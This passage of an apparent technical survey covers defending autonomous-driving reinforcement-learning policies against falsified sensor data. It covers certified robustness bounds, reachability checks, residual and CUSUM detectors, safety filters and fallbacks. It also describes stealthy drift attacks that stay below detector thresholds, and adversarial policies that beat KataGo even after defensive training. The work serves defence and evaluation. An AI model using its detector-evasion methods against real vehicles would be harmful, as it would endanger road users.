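The linear bounds equal the true minimums in this example, but in larger networks they are usually too low, and the gap grows as ε increases. In one case, the lowest value Everett and colleagues found by sampling was 0.30, while the bound was 0.16.

Upper bounds show how much return the cautious choice could give up. In the example, the linear method proves that no action has an estimated return above 19.2 anywhere in the range. Braking therefore loses at most 19.2 − 4.2 = 15 compared with the best action for the true gap (the actual maximum loss is 10). This limit is the certificate, and it is only as reliable as the network's estimate of the return.

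Everett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that moves at 1 metre per second and chooses among 11 changes of heading to avoid a pedestrian. The attacker falsified the pedestrian's position. Raising ε reduced collisions, but the reward fell sharply above about 0.2. At 2.0, the robot moved away from the pedestrian and never reached its goal, even with true readings. With the defence, each decision took 1.85 milliseconds instead of 0.30, which is still fast enough for a vehicle. On a pole-balancing task, an attack cut the average score from the maximum of 200 to 105, and the defence restored it to 200.

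This method, CARRL, takes its name from an earlier version, *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning that Wei and colleagues developed for left turns has the same acronym but is unrelated. It has measured success rates but no certified bound.

### Adding noise to the observations

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies a run's total reward rather than a single decision. The policy adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation. If the attacker's changes are small compared with the noise, runs with and without the attack are statistically hard to tell apart, so their outcomes cannot differ much.

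Suppose the noisy policy completes a manoeuvre with probability p when nobody attacks. Under attack,

probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B ÷ σ)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. B is the attacker's budget for the run, found by squaring every change to every input at every step, adding the squares and taking the square root. If p is 95 per cent and B equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74 per cent. If B is twice σ, the guarantee falls to 36 per cent. To bound an average return, Kumar and colleagues apply the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible return and add up the results.

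The attacker may watch the whole run, adapt to it and save the budget for critical moments, but must not know the next noise sample. The proof makes no assumptions about how the vehicle or the traffic behaves. However, p has to come from test runs under the conditions in which the policy will operate. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 simulated runs for each bound, which holds with 95 per cent confidence.

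In pole balancing and a one-point version of Pong, the guaranteed average score was higher than an undefended policy's measured score under attack. The guarantees did not extend to a full game of Pong. The car-following attack in the first section shows why episode length matters. An error of 0.5 metres per second in each of 600 readings uses a budget of 0.5 × √600, or 12.2 metres per second. To keep B equal to σ, the policy would have to add noise of 12.2 metres per second to readings of a leader travelling at 25 metres per second.

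Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, also certify individual actions. They average the Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation and calculate a *certified radius*, within which no change to the observation can alter the chosen action:

radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.029. For an attacker who alters only a distance that the policy divides by 200 metres, this radius equals 5.9 metres, and obtaining it requires noise with a standard deviation of 20 metres. Adding more noise eventually shrinks the radius, because it brings the two averages closer together.

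If every change stays within the radius at its step, no action changes and the return is safe too. But the argument fails if the two best actions are nearly tied at even one step, so Wu and colleagues also bound the return directly. If the attacker can make a change of size ε at each of H steps, the median return under attack is at least as high as a lower percentile of the returns without attack:

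percentile = Φ(−ε√H ÷ σ)

With 30 steps, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, this is the 29th percentile. A third type of bound comes from searching every sequence of actions the attack could cause. It gives an absolute minimum, but only where the same actions always have the same result, which is not true of traffic.

Wu and colleagues applied these bounds to nine training methods. The smoothness penalty described in the previous section gave some of the strongest guarantees. Some methods that scored equally well under the attack the researchers tried had very different guarantees.

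### Training for a larger certified radius

Earlier work mostly certified policies that had trained on ordinary noise. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) changed the training. The formula for the radius shows that a policy is harder to mislead when its best action is clearly ahead of the second-best, so certified-radius-maximising policy training (CAMP) adds a penalty whenever this lead is too small under noise. On its own, the penalty inflates the Q-values, so CAMP also trains a second network in the ordinary way and teaches the first to imitate its choices.

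Each radius in the table limits the total size of the attack over a whole run. For the three video games, noise and radii are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Task | Noise σ | Where CAMP raised the guaranteed return | GPU hours, CAMP | GPU hours, noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, one frame | 0.2–1.0 | Mainly at radii of 0.2–0.8 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Pole balancing, five frames | 0.2–1.0 | Doubled at radii of 0.2–1.0 with σ = 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
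| Highway driving | 0.4–2.0 | At every noise level | 13.78 | 7.00 |
| Pong, one point | 0.05–0.1 | Mainly at radii of 0.04–0.25 | 27.91 | 12.73 |
| Freeway | 0.05–0.1 | Mainly at radii of 0.15–0.4 | 29.75 | 14.60 |
| Bank Heist | 0.05–0.1 | Mainly at radii up to 0.3 | 20.11 | 19.63 |

The driving task uses Highway, a simple simulator in which the policy observes the motion of nearby cars and picks from a short list of manoeuvres. Wu and colleagues also used Highway. Neither team certified a policy on a real car, and Kumar and colleagues did not test driving.

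By default, the Highway simulator scales its observations to lie between −1 and 1, so noise of 1.2 or 2.0 would swamp them. A policy that still earns a good return may have learned to drive in a way that hardly depends on other cars, such as keeping to one lane at low speed. Comparing it with a policy that ignores its observations would show whether it has.

CAMP performs about as well as the ordinary policy when there is no noise in training or operation. It scored 195.8 in five-frame pole balancing, compared with 199.5 for the ordinary policy, and matched or slightly beat it in the other three tasks for which Wang and colleagues give figures. They give no such figures for Highway. But the guarantee covers only the policy that acts on noisy observations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that noise lowers the return significantly, and that the guaranteed return drops rapidly towards zero as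 the radius grows.

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) measures this loss of performance on a different task, in which several agents find routes without colliding. Smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent for all the training methods. The researchers therefore chose to deploy the policy without noise, and their certificate does not apply to that policy.

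The policies also remained vulnerable at some moments. In 10,000 runs of pole balancing, the best action's smallest lead over the second-best was at most about 0.0002 under any of the CAMP settings. A guarantee for every action would fail at such a moment, though a bound on the whole run can still hold if some actions change.

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a score that penalises variable returns:

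score = (1 ÷ β) × log(average of e^(β × return)), with β below zero

With β = −0.1, a policy that always earns 20 scores 20, while one that earns 26 nine times in ten and nothing the tenth time scores only 17.9, despite its higher average of 23.4. Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally improved the guarantees, especially against larger attacks, but too much made the policies overcautious and the guarantees worse. They tested on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, but not on driving.

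### What a certificate leaves out

Errors beyond the bound, such as those from an attack that hides a whole object, are outside the guarantee.

Even a guaranteed action can lead to a crash if the vehicle responds differently than expected. Suppose a proof shows that a network will command braking of at least 4 metres per second squared when a car travelling at 13 metres per second has an obstacle 25 metres ahead. On a dry road, the car stops within about 21 metres. On snow that limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres and hits the obstacle.

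A guaranteed return does not rule out collisions either. With the left-turn reward from the previous section, the average return would still be about 95 per cent of normal if one run in ten crashed halfway through.

Policy smoothing can bound the collision rate directly if only runs without a collision count as successes. The number of test runs limits how strong the guarantee can be. If 10,000 runs produce no collision, p is at least 99.97 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Against an attack with B equal to σ, the formula guarantees success in only 99.25 per cent of runs, which allows a collision in about one run in 130, far too many for a road vehicle.

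### Joining the network to the vehicle's motion

*Reachability analysis* addresses collisions by combining a bound on the network's output with a model of how the vehicle moves. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this in three steps:

1. For each state on a grid, calculate every command the network could give if its reading of the state were wrong by up to the bound.
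2. Let an imaginary opponent choose any of these commands at each moment.
3. Work backwards from the collision states to find every state from which the opponent can force a collision within a set time.

From any other state, the modelled vehicle is safe for that time, whatever the errors within the bound.

They first studied a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula used those estimates to steer it. The analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on a runway 20 metres wide for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68 per cent of the errors on test images. When the limits were widened to cover 99.7 per cent, the same controller was unsafe. The limits were based on ordinary errors, and an attacker could cause larger ones.

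In the second study, a neural network steered a rover around obstacles at 1 metre per second while its position error grew by 0.1 metres every second. Bounding the network's commands took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and working backwards over five seconds of motion took another 20 seconds. The team also analysed the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate, and found many unsafe states that 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state missed. Random noise similarly missed the car-following attack in the first section.

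Many earlier tools enclose the possible states in simple shapes, which adds some overestimation at every step. In a simplified rover test over horizons of up to 2.5 seconds, the region that one such tool, NNV, marked as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

The grid method gives tighter results but is hard to scale. The rover has three state variables, two for position and one for heading. With 100 values for each and 100 time steps, the grid has 100 million points, and every further variable multiplies that by 100. A basic car-following problem, with a gap and two speeds, would be small enough for this method. The I-24 controller also uses its own speed over the past half second, which adds variables. The left-turn policy observes vehicles in six directions, which takes far too many variables for a grid.

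Lin and colleagues suggest learned approximations as a way to handle larger systems. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) takes this approach for road vehicles, training a network to output the reachable states directly so that a car can check its safety while driving. This is faster, but an approximation can miss a dangerous state, so the network's output is a proof only if someone also bounds the approximation error.

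## Detecting false data and overriding unsafe actions on the road

A certified bound does not cover larger errors, so a defended vehicle also has to look for false data while it drives. It first compares its readings with one another and with a motion model, and raises an alarm if they disagree. It then corrects or discards the suspect reading. Next, it checks the policy's proposed action, and finally it moves to a fallback, such as slowing down, if it can no longer drive normally.

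Most of the evidence covers either detecting false data or overriding unsafe actions, but not both. Demontis and colleagues found that very few defences for learned policies had been evaluated on driving, and none had been tested on a real vehicle.

### Comparing the sensors

If the lidar detects an object and the camera does not, the object may be a phantom, or the camera may have missed something real. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirrors that mislead lidar, gives the example of an obstacle in low light that only the lidar detects. A simple consistency check would discard the correct detection, and the car would drive into the obstacle. A mismatch does not show which sensor is wrong, so the check has to allow for the conditions in which each sensor normally fails.

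Even when data from different sensors agree, they may be false. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted matching false objects into camera images and lidar data and found that they could compromise perception that combines the two. Khan edited the data instead of attacking physical sensors, so the work does not show how hard it would be to synchronise two such attacks on a road.

Another check follows each object over time. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares where an object appears with where its motion should have taken it. *ADoPT* (2023) applies this kind of check to the raw lidar points, because object-detection software can lose small objects such as pedestrians. A phantom that appears briefly or jumps around should fail such a test, but the 2021 paper left to future work attacks that persist over many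 frames.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) simulated persistent attacks on 195 recorded drives. The phantom cars lasted 3.2 seconds. Some stayed at a fixed point on the road and came closer as a parked car would, so a test for plausible motion would probably accept them. Among nine object detectors, those that scored best on normal data tended to keep track of real cars better when the attack erased lidar points, but they also accepted phantoms more readily. The team traced this partly to the common practice of pasting recorded objects into new scenes during training. A carmaker that chooses a detector for its accuracy on normal data could therefore get one that is easier to fool with phantoms.

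### Comparing readings with a motion model

A motion model predicts each reading in advance, as in the bandit method for car-following, and the difference between reading and prediction is the *residual*, r. The usual test for a single channel is

alarm if r² ÷ S > 6.6

where S is the normal variance of the residual. With normally distributed noise, 1 per cent of honest readings exceed this threshold. If the prediction of speed is typically off by 0.2 metres per second, the alarm sounds at an error of about 0.52. The *chi-squared test* extends this to several channels at once.

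The test judges each reading separately, so an attacker can hold the residual just below 2.6 standard deviations indefinitely. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test keeps a running total instead:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + |r| − b)

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector subtracts an allowance b from the size of each residual, keeps a running total of the results, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The allowance has to exceed the average size of a residual when there is no attack, which is 0.8 standard deviations. If b is 1.2, any steady residual above 1.2 standard deviations eventually causes an alarm, which leaves the attacker less than half as much room as a chi-squared detector would. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) explains that the attacker generally has less room because designers usually set b well below the chi-squared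 threshold.

The sign of the residual can also reveal an attack. Without an attack, residuals are positive as often as negative, so the chance that 20 independent residuals in a row all have the same sign is about one in 500,000. The monitor in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) checks for such patterns, which stops an attacker from steadily pushing the residual in one direction while keeping it below the threshold.

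A recording of earlier, genuine readings can pass all these tests. *Dynamic watermarking* addresses this by adding a small random signal to the vehicle's commands and checking that the readings respond to it, which old readings do not. *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) describes how the method repeatedly detected such replays in a simulator and on a one-tenth-scale rover. The method would probably miss an attacker who reads the true measurements as they arrive and alters them slightly, because the altered values would still contain the response.

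### Errors that build up below the threshold

The damage from a small, undetected error depends on whether the vehicle forgets it. In *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) prove a result that, in simplified form, reads

error after n steps = c × (λ + λ² + … + λⁿ)

Here c is the error each step adds, and λ is the share of the existing error that carries over. If c is 1 centimetre and λ is 0.9, the total never exceeds 9 centimetres. If λ is 1, the total reaches 10 metres after 1,000 steps, while the residual at each step looks the same as at the start. A car's position in its lane has a λ of 1 because no physical force returns the car to the centre. The gap in the speed-only car-following rule from the first section also has a λ of 1.

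The team falsified the lane-position reading of a simulated small electric car travelling at 20 km/h. The car strayed 2.51 metres, when the edge of its lane was 0.9 metres away. The residual test raised an alarm on 0.7 per cent of readings during the attack, compared with 0.9 per cent without an attack. On a test rig that ran a truck model in real time, the speed drifted by up to 7.7 km/h in a run of about 17 minutes, again without an unusual number of alarms. The attacker needed access to the vehicle's internal network and recordings of normal driving, but no knowledge of the detector.

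Five learned intrusion detectors were each set to a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The two that monitor only the falsified channel flagged 0.1 per cent of the attacked readings. The three that compare several channels flagged 23 to 28 per cent, although two of these had trained on examples of this attack. The study counts all five as evaded, but these three raised alarms at about 25 times the normal rate, and a rule that counted alarms over a short period would probably have detected that. The warning might still come late, because these detectors respond to the car's drift and not to the false reading itself. The same team concludes that the best defence is to check for consistency across channels.

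*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) weakens that conclusion with a later attack on the same simulated car. The monitors, which again included five learned detectors, each raised alarms on at most 2.4 per cent of readings, compared with 66 to 100 per cent under cruder attacks. The car strayed 1.25 metres, half as far as before but still out of its lane.

A real car would probably leave its lane more slowly than the reported timing implies. The simulated car spent 9.21 seconds outside the lane during a 9.6-second attack, so it must have left within 0.4 seconds. From a straight course, that would take a sideways acceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The car was changing lanes, however, and may already have been moving sideways.

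A slower departure is also harder to catch. To drift one metre in ten seconds, a car at 20 km/h has to point about 1 degree off course, while a car at 108 km/h has to point only about 0.2 degrees off. A heading sensor that detects a 1-degree error might miss one of 0.2 degrees.

The result also affects how carmakers rank threats. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, scores an attack's risk by its impact and feasibility. Ud din and Ahmed found that this method gave their attack and four cruder ones the same maximum risk score, though the vehicle's monitors would catch the cruder ones almost at once. They propose including the measured detection rate in the score.

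As in car-following, a reference that the attacker cannot shift limits the error a slow drift can cause. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a false drift of 1 centimetre per second produced a position error of 3.6 metres in simulated drones after 400 seconds. Giving some of the drones an independent position reference kept the whole swarm's error near 0.5 metres. A car could use landmarks on a trusted map as its reference.

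### Watching the policy

Another group of detectors monitors how the policy reacts to an observation. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the current camera frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy runs on both the real frame and the predicted one, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the policy gives "brake" 80 per cent and "hold" 20 per cent on the predicted frame, but 10 and 90 on the real one, the total is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 out of a possible 2. When the total passes a threshold, the policy acts on the predicted frame.

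In five Atari games, this defence kept scores high even when many frames were false. However, the attacker did not know about the defence, which also needs accurate predictions. These are much harder to make in traffic than in a video game. A phantom car that moves realistically might also appear in the predicted frame, which would then match the false one.

The detector of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, uses the shape of the policy's loss, a number that is low when the policy strongly favours its chosen action. The detector changes the observation slightly and measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line forecast:

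curvature score = loss after the change − (loss before it + slope × change)

On normal observations the score is clearly negative. An attacker's search tends to end where the loss curves less and the score is higher. The method takes little computation, since it needs one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy.

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues monitored the activations inside a driving policy in the Highway simulator. They trained 11 standard anomaly detectors on 500 samples of normal driving and tested them on attacks that forced the car to brake, speed up or keep changing lanes. Eight of the detectors separated attacked from normal samples almost perfectly. But the attacker's changes could be large enough to move nine inputs across their entire range, and smaller changes may be harder to detect.

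| What the detector checks | Test | False alarms | Attacked readings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame prediction (Lin and colleagues) | Five Atari games | No single rate given | No single rate given |
| Curvature, attacker unaware (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Seven Atari games | 1% | 0–31% |
| Curvature, attacker aware | Seven Atari games | 1% | 15–62% |
| Activations, detector chosen for the crash test (Pintor and colleagues) | Simulated highway | 10% | At most about 5%, inferred from the published scores |
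| Residual, stealthy attack (ud din and colleagues) | Simulated lane change | About 1% | 99% |
| Several channels, same attack | Simulated lane change | 1% | 72–77% |

The ranges in the curvature rows come from different games and, in the first row, different attacks. An attacker who knew about the curvature detector gave up at most a tenth of the attack's effect to hide better. The detector missed 14 per cent on average against the corresponding attack by an unaware attacker, and 37 per cent against the aware attacker.

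### How many alarms justify a stop

At ten readings a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 360 false alarms an hour. One remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. The table assumes that the detector flags 63 per cent of attacked readings, the average rate against the aware attacker, and that readings are independent.

| Alarms in a row before acting | Time between false stops | Average delay in detecting an attack | Distance covered at 15 m/s |
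|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.4 s | 6 m |
| 3 | 28 hours | 0.8 s | 12 m |
| 4 | 2,800 hours | 1.4 s | 22 m |

Real errors are not independent, because rain or glare can disturb readings for minutes, so false stops would be more frequent than in the table. An attack that needs only a few false readings could also end before the fourth alarm.

Pintor and colleagues report that their detector prevented crashes, but they accepted false alarms on 10 per cent of readings, and a single alarm ended the run, as though the car had stopped in an emergency lane. If false alarms were independent, 98.5 per cent of normal 40-step runs would end in a false stop. A detector that stopped every car immediately would have prevented all the crashes too, so a test like this should also report how many normal journeys the car completes.

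The alarm rule can itself be learned. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats detection as a game in which the defender tries to keep travel times short and is penalized for each false alarm. It covers route choice, where a wrong decision adds minutes to a trip, rather than control of a moving car.

### Replacing the suspect reading

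After an alarm, the car must work out which channel to distrust. The learned weights in the car-following game shifted trust gradually. The method in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) instead uses the pattern of alerts to estimate which sensors are under attack, and probes the system to learn more. It has not been tried on a vehicle, but on a pole-balancing task it did much better than established estimators, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors.

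The car can then use a *virtual sensor*, a calculated value that stands in for the missing reading. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that replaces a false satellite altitude with one predicted from physics. Recovery improved slightly when the drone also used its remaining good sensors.

Virtual sensors soon become inaccurate. If the predicted acceleration is wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 0.2 metres after two seconds, 5 metres after ten and 20 metres after twenty. Virtual sensors are therefore accurate enough for an emergency stop from 15 metres per second, which takes two seconds, but not for continuing a journey. They also work only for the car's own motion. If the vehicle ahead brakes unexpectedly at 7.6 metres per second squared, a prediction that it will hold its speed is wrong by 3.8 metres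 after one second.

### Filtering the action

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the vehicle. It lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones, whatever the policy has learned. The I-24 failsafe in the first section was a basic example.

One method uses *reachable sets*, the positions and speeds that the vehicle could reach after a given action. An action is acceptable if the car could still stop safely afterwards. Take a car at 15 metres per second that can brake at 7.6 metres per second squared, with a stationary obstacle ahead. It needs

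15² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 14.8 metres to stop.

If the filter runs ten times a second, it can let the car hold its speed for one more step only if the obstacle is at least 16.3 metres away, because the car covers 1.5 metres in that step. Accelerating at 7.6 metres per second squared during the step requires 17.9 metres. In traffic, the filter must also calculate where other road users could go. If it accounts for everything they might do, the car may never find a gap to enter.

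A *control barrier function* replaces the set with one number, h, that stays at or above zero as long as the car can stop in time:

h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

The filter limits how fast h may fall, by requiring its rate of change to be at least −αh. The car can approach quickly while h is large but must brake harder as h nears zero. For a stationary obstacle, this becomes

acceleration ≤ braking rate × (αh ÷ speed − 1)

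If the policy proposes an acceleration above the allowed maximum, the filter substitutes the maximum. The middle column below gives this maximum for the car at 15 metres per second with α = 0.5, and the last column gives it when the distance reading is 10 metres too long.

| True distance | Limit with a true reading (m/s²) | Limit with the false reading (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 3.85 | 6.38 |
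| 40 m | −1.22 | 1.32 |
| 30 m | −3.75 | −1.22 |
| 20 m | −6.28 | −3.75 |
| 14.8 m | −7.60 | −5.07 |

A filter that reads the falsified sensor acts on the wrong distance, even if its mathematics is sound. At 40 metres, the car should already be braking, but the filter would let it accelerate. The simpler filter brakes only at the last moment. If it begins full braking when the sensor reads 14.8 metres, the obstacle is really 4.8 metres away, and the car hits it at 44 km/h.

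The designer can subtract the largest possible error from the reading. If the range may be overstated by 10 metres, the car needs a measured clearance of 24.8 metres. If its own speed reading may also be 0.75 metres per second too low, it needs 26.3 metres. This restores the guarantee for errors within those limits, as long as the brakes perform as expected. But when the reading is accurate, the car stops 10 metres short of everything, and it would not close the gap in a queue. A separate short-range sensor that the attacker cannot reach would allow a smaller margin.

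A larger margin also does not protect against false obstacles. The filter reacts to them as it would to real ones, so an attacker could fake an obstacle to force an emergency stop.

### Choosing a fallback

Stopping in response to an alarm can serve the attacker if the car is in a live lane. One of the attacks in the work by Pintor and colleagues only stops the car in such a lane, and they note that other vehicles might run into it. For their fallback, they assume that the car reaches an emergency lane, but they did not simulate the manoeuvre.

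The harder a car brakes, the more likely the car behind is to hit it. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 7.6 metres per second squared, they collide, because the driver behind would need a gap of 45 metres to stop in time. If the front car brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, the gap shrinks by only about 3 metres before the driver behind, braking hard, matches its speed. But the gentle stop takes 15 seconds and 225 metres, while the hard stop takes 4 seconds and 59 metres. Gentle braking therefore suits a suspicious reading on a clear road, but not a likely obstacle close ahead.

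Slowing down without stopping is often the better first step, because stopping distance falls with the square of speed. The car in the filter example needs 14.8 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but only 4.8 metres from 8.5 metres per second. At the lower speed and a measured clearance of 14.8 metres, it could stop in time even if the reading were 10 metres too high. If the alarm is false, slowing down delays the passengers by a few seconds.

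Pulling over is safer than stopping in the lane if the car still has trustworthy sensors to the side and rear. The car can still pull over safely with a false forward radar reading, but it may not be able to with a false position, because it could misjudge where the shoulder begins. A supervising driver can take over instead, but a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 30 metres for every second the driver hesitates. A driverless taxi has no supervising driver, so it must keep enough independent sensing to complete the manoeuvre alone.

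## Testing whether a defence works

Most teams in the preceding sections tested their defence against an attack they had built themselves, in one or two simulated road scenes. A low collision rate in such a test can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak. Telling these apart requires a series of increasingly hard and realistic tests, with enough runs in each to rule out luck.

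### From clean driving to a closed track

The sequence below puts the cheapest tests first. If the designers change the system after it fails a stage, they have to repeat the earlier stages, because a change that stops one attack may make normal driving worse.

| Stage | What the tester changes | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Clean driving | Nothing, with the defence off and then on | Collisions, completed trips, travel time, needless stops |
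| Random noise | Sensor noise, missing readings, late messages | The same, and how often the safety filter overrides the policy |
| Attacks known from training | The adversary the policy trained against | Collisions and completed trips at each attack size |
| Unseen attacks | Other channels, timing and goals | The same, and the share of attacks detected and the delay |
| Adaptive attacks | A new adversary, trained against the finished defence | Highest collision rate found, and the computing time it took |
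| Changed traffic and vehicle | Denser traffic, a slippery road or a heavier load, with and without an attack | Collisions, completed trips, shortest time to collision |
| Hardware in the loop | The real onboard computer, connected to the simulator | Delay from reading to command, missed deadlines |
| Closed track | The real vehicle, with soft obstacles | Closest approach, stopping distance, difference from the simulator's forecast |

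Many of these measures come from Demontis and colleagues, who want attacks judged by collisions and traffic violations as well as by lost reward. For defences that act while the car drives, they also want to measure false alarms, delay, recovery after an attack and the effect on traffic.

Each attack needs to be tested under four conditions: no attack and no defence, the defence alone, the attack alone, and both together. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports tests of all four on a simulated humanoid robot. The scoring left out any attack that failed to disrupt the undefended robot, so harmless attacks did not count as successes for the defence.

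Testing the defence alone matters because some defences do more harm than the attack. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of policy, attack and defence for 600 episodes each. They divided the return across five attack sizes by the undefended policy's return without an attack, so a score of 1 means no loss. On the Highway simulator, none of the three attacks lowered the undefended SAC policy's score. Averaging the last three observations, which should dilute false readings, cut the score by almost half. A detector that replaced suspicious observations with the last one it had accepted cut the score by about 84 per cent.

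In the same benchmark, the PPO policy on Highway scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence. This perfect score can be misleading, because a policy that chooses the same manoeuvre whatever it observes would also produce it. Testers can check for this by feeding the policy observations from a different run. If its actions stay the same, it is robust only because it does not respond to traffic.

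Another inexpensive check uses recordings of real drives. In this *open-loop* evaluation, as described in *AD²* (2026), testers give the policy recorded sensor data and compare its planned path with the one an expert driver took. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, did this with data from real intersections. They found that accuracy on clean data was a poor guide to robustness, because policies with about equal accuracy differed greatly under attack. The attacks moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres.

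A recording cannot replace a *closed-loop* test, in which the policy's actions change what it observes next. The slow car-following attack in the first section works by gradually closing the gap between the cars. The policy's actions cannot change the gap in a recording, so the effect of the attack would never appear.

In the changed-traffic stage, testers need situations that the policy did not encounter in training. Lichtlé and colleagues trained the I-24 controller on four recorded drives and evaluated it on six others. Testers need to evaluate a defence in the same way, but with the attack running, because a policy that withstands false data on a dry road may fail when the stopping distance is also longer.

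Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal delays that don't appear when a simulator pauses while the software calculates. At 15 metres per second, each extra tenth of a second adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance. Demontis and colleagues point out that defences added at run time often slow a system that has to respond in real time, whereas adversarial training does its extra computation in advance. They also want defences to use sensors the vehicle already carries, since a maker of camera-only cars is unlikely to add lidar just for security.

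On a closed track, testers can insert the false readings in software, which avoids broadcasting false signals. The track test is mainly a check on the simulator. If the simulator predicted a closest approach of 5 metres and the car came within 2 metres, the collision rates from the earlier stages are probably too low.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Researchers have gone through many rounds of defending and attacking image classifiers. *Position* (2025) recounts how adversarial training countered single-step attacks, how attackers then moved to multi-step attacks, and how a defence against those also failed. Each defence was designed for a particular attack, and the next attacker used a different one.

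Much of the testing in reinforcement learning still doesn't let the attacker adapt to the defence. The attacks in the RoAd-RL benchmark use the policy's internal calculations but ignore the defence in front of it. One attack also appears to have been weaker than intended. On a simulated lunar lander, a one-step attack reduced a Q-learning policy's score to 0.793, while a ten-step attack, which should be at least as harmful, reduced it only to 0.848. Each of the ten steps was a tenth of the permitted change, so the attack reached the full limit only if every step went in the same direction. As in the left-turn results, this reversal suggests that the supposedly stronger attack missed a more harmful one.

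The clearest evidence that a defence can pass every fixed test and still fail comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The adversary played poor Go by normal standards. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer.

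KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from this attack to the program's training, and the defended version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the defended program (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). This raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent and took 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence.

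Tseng and colleagues also built their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against KataGo. The table gives results for both defences. *Search steps* measure how much KataGo calculates before each move, and 64 are enough for superhuman play.

| Defended program | New attack | Search steps | Games the attack won |
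|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

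The 27 per cent comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, and the 4 per cent from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. Both figures show that extra calculation helped the defended program, though not against every attack. The separately trained adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the program it beat.

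The nine-round defence is the closest parallel to adversarial training for driving. In each round, the program quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 per cent of games. A new adversary then beat the final program in four games out of five at 512 search steps, a weakness that testing against only the training adversaries would have missed.

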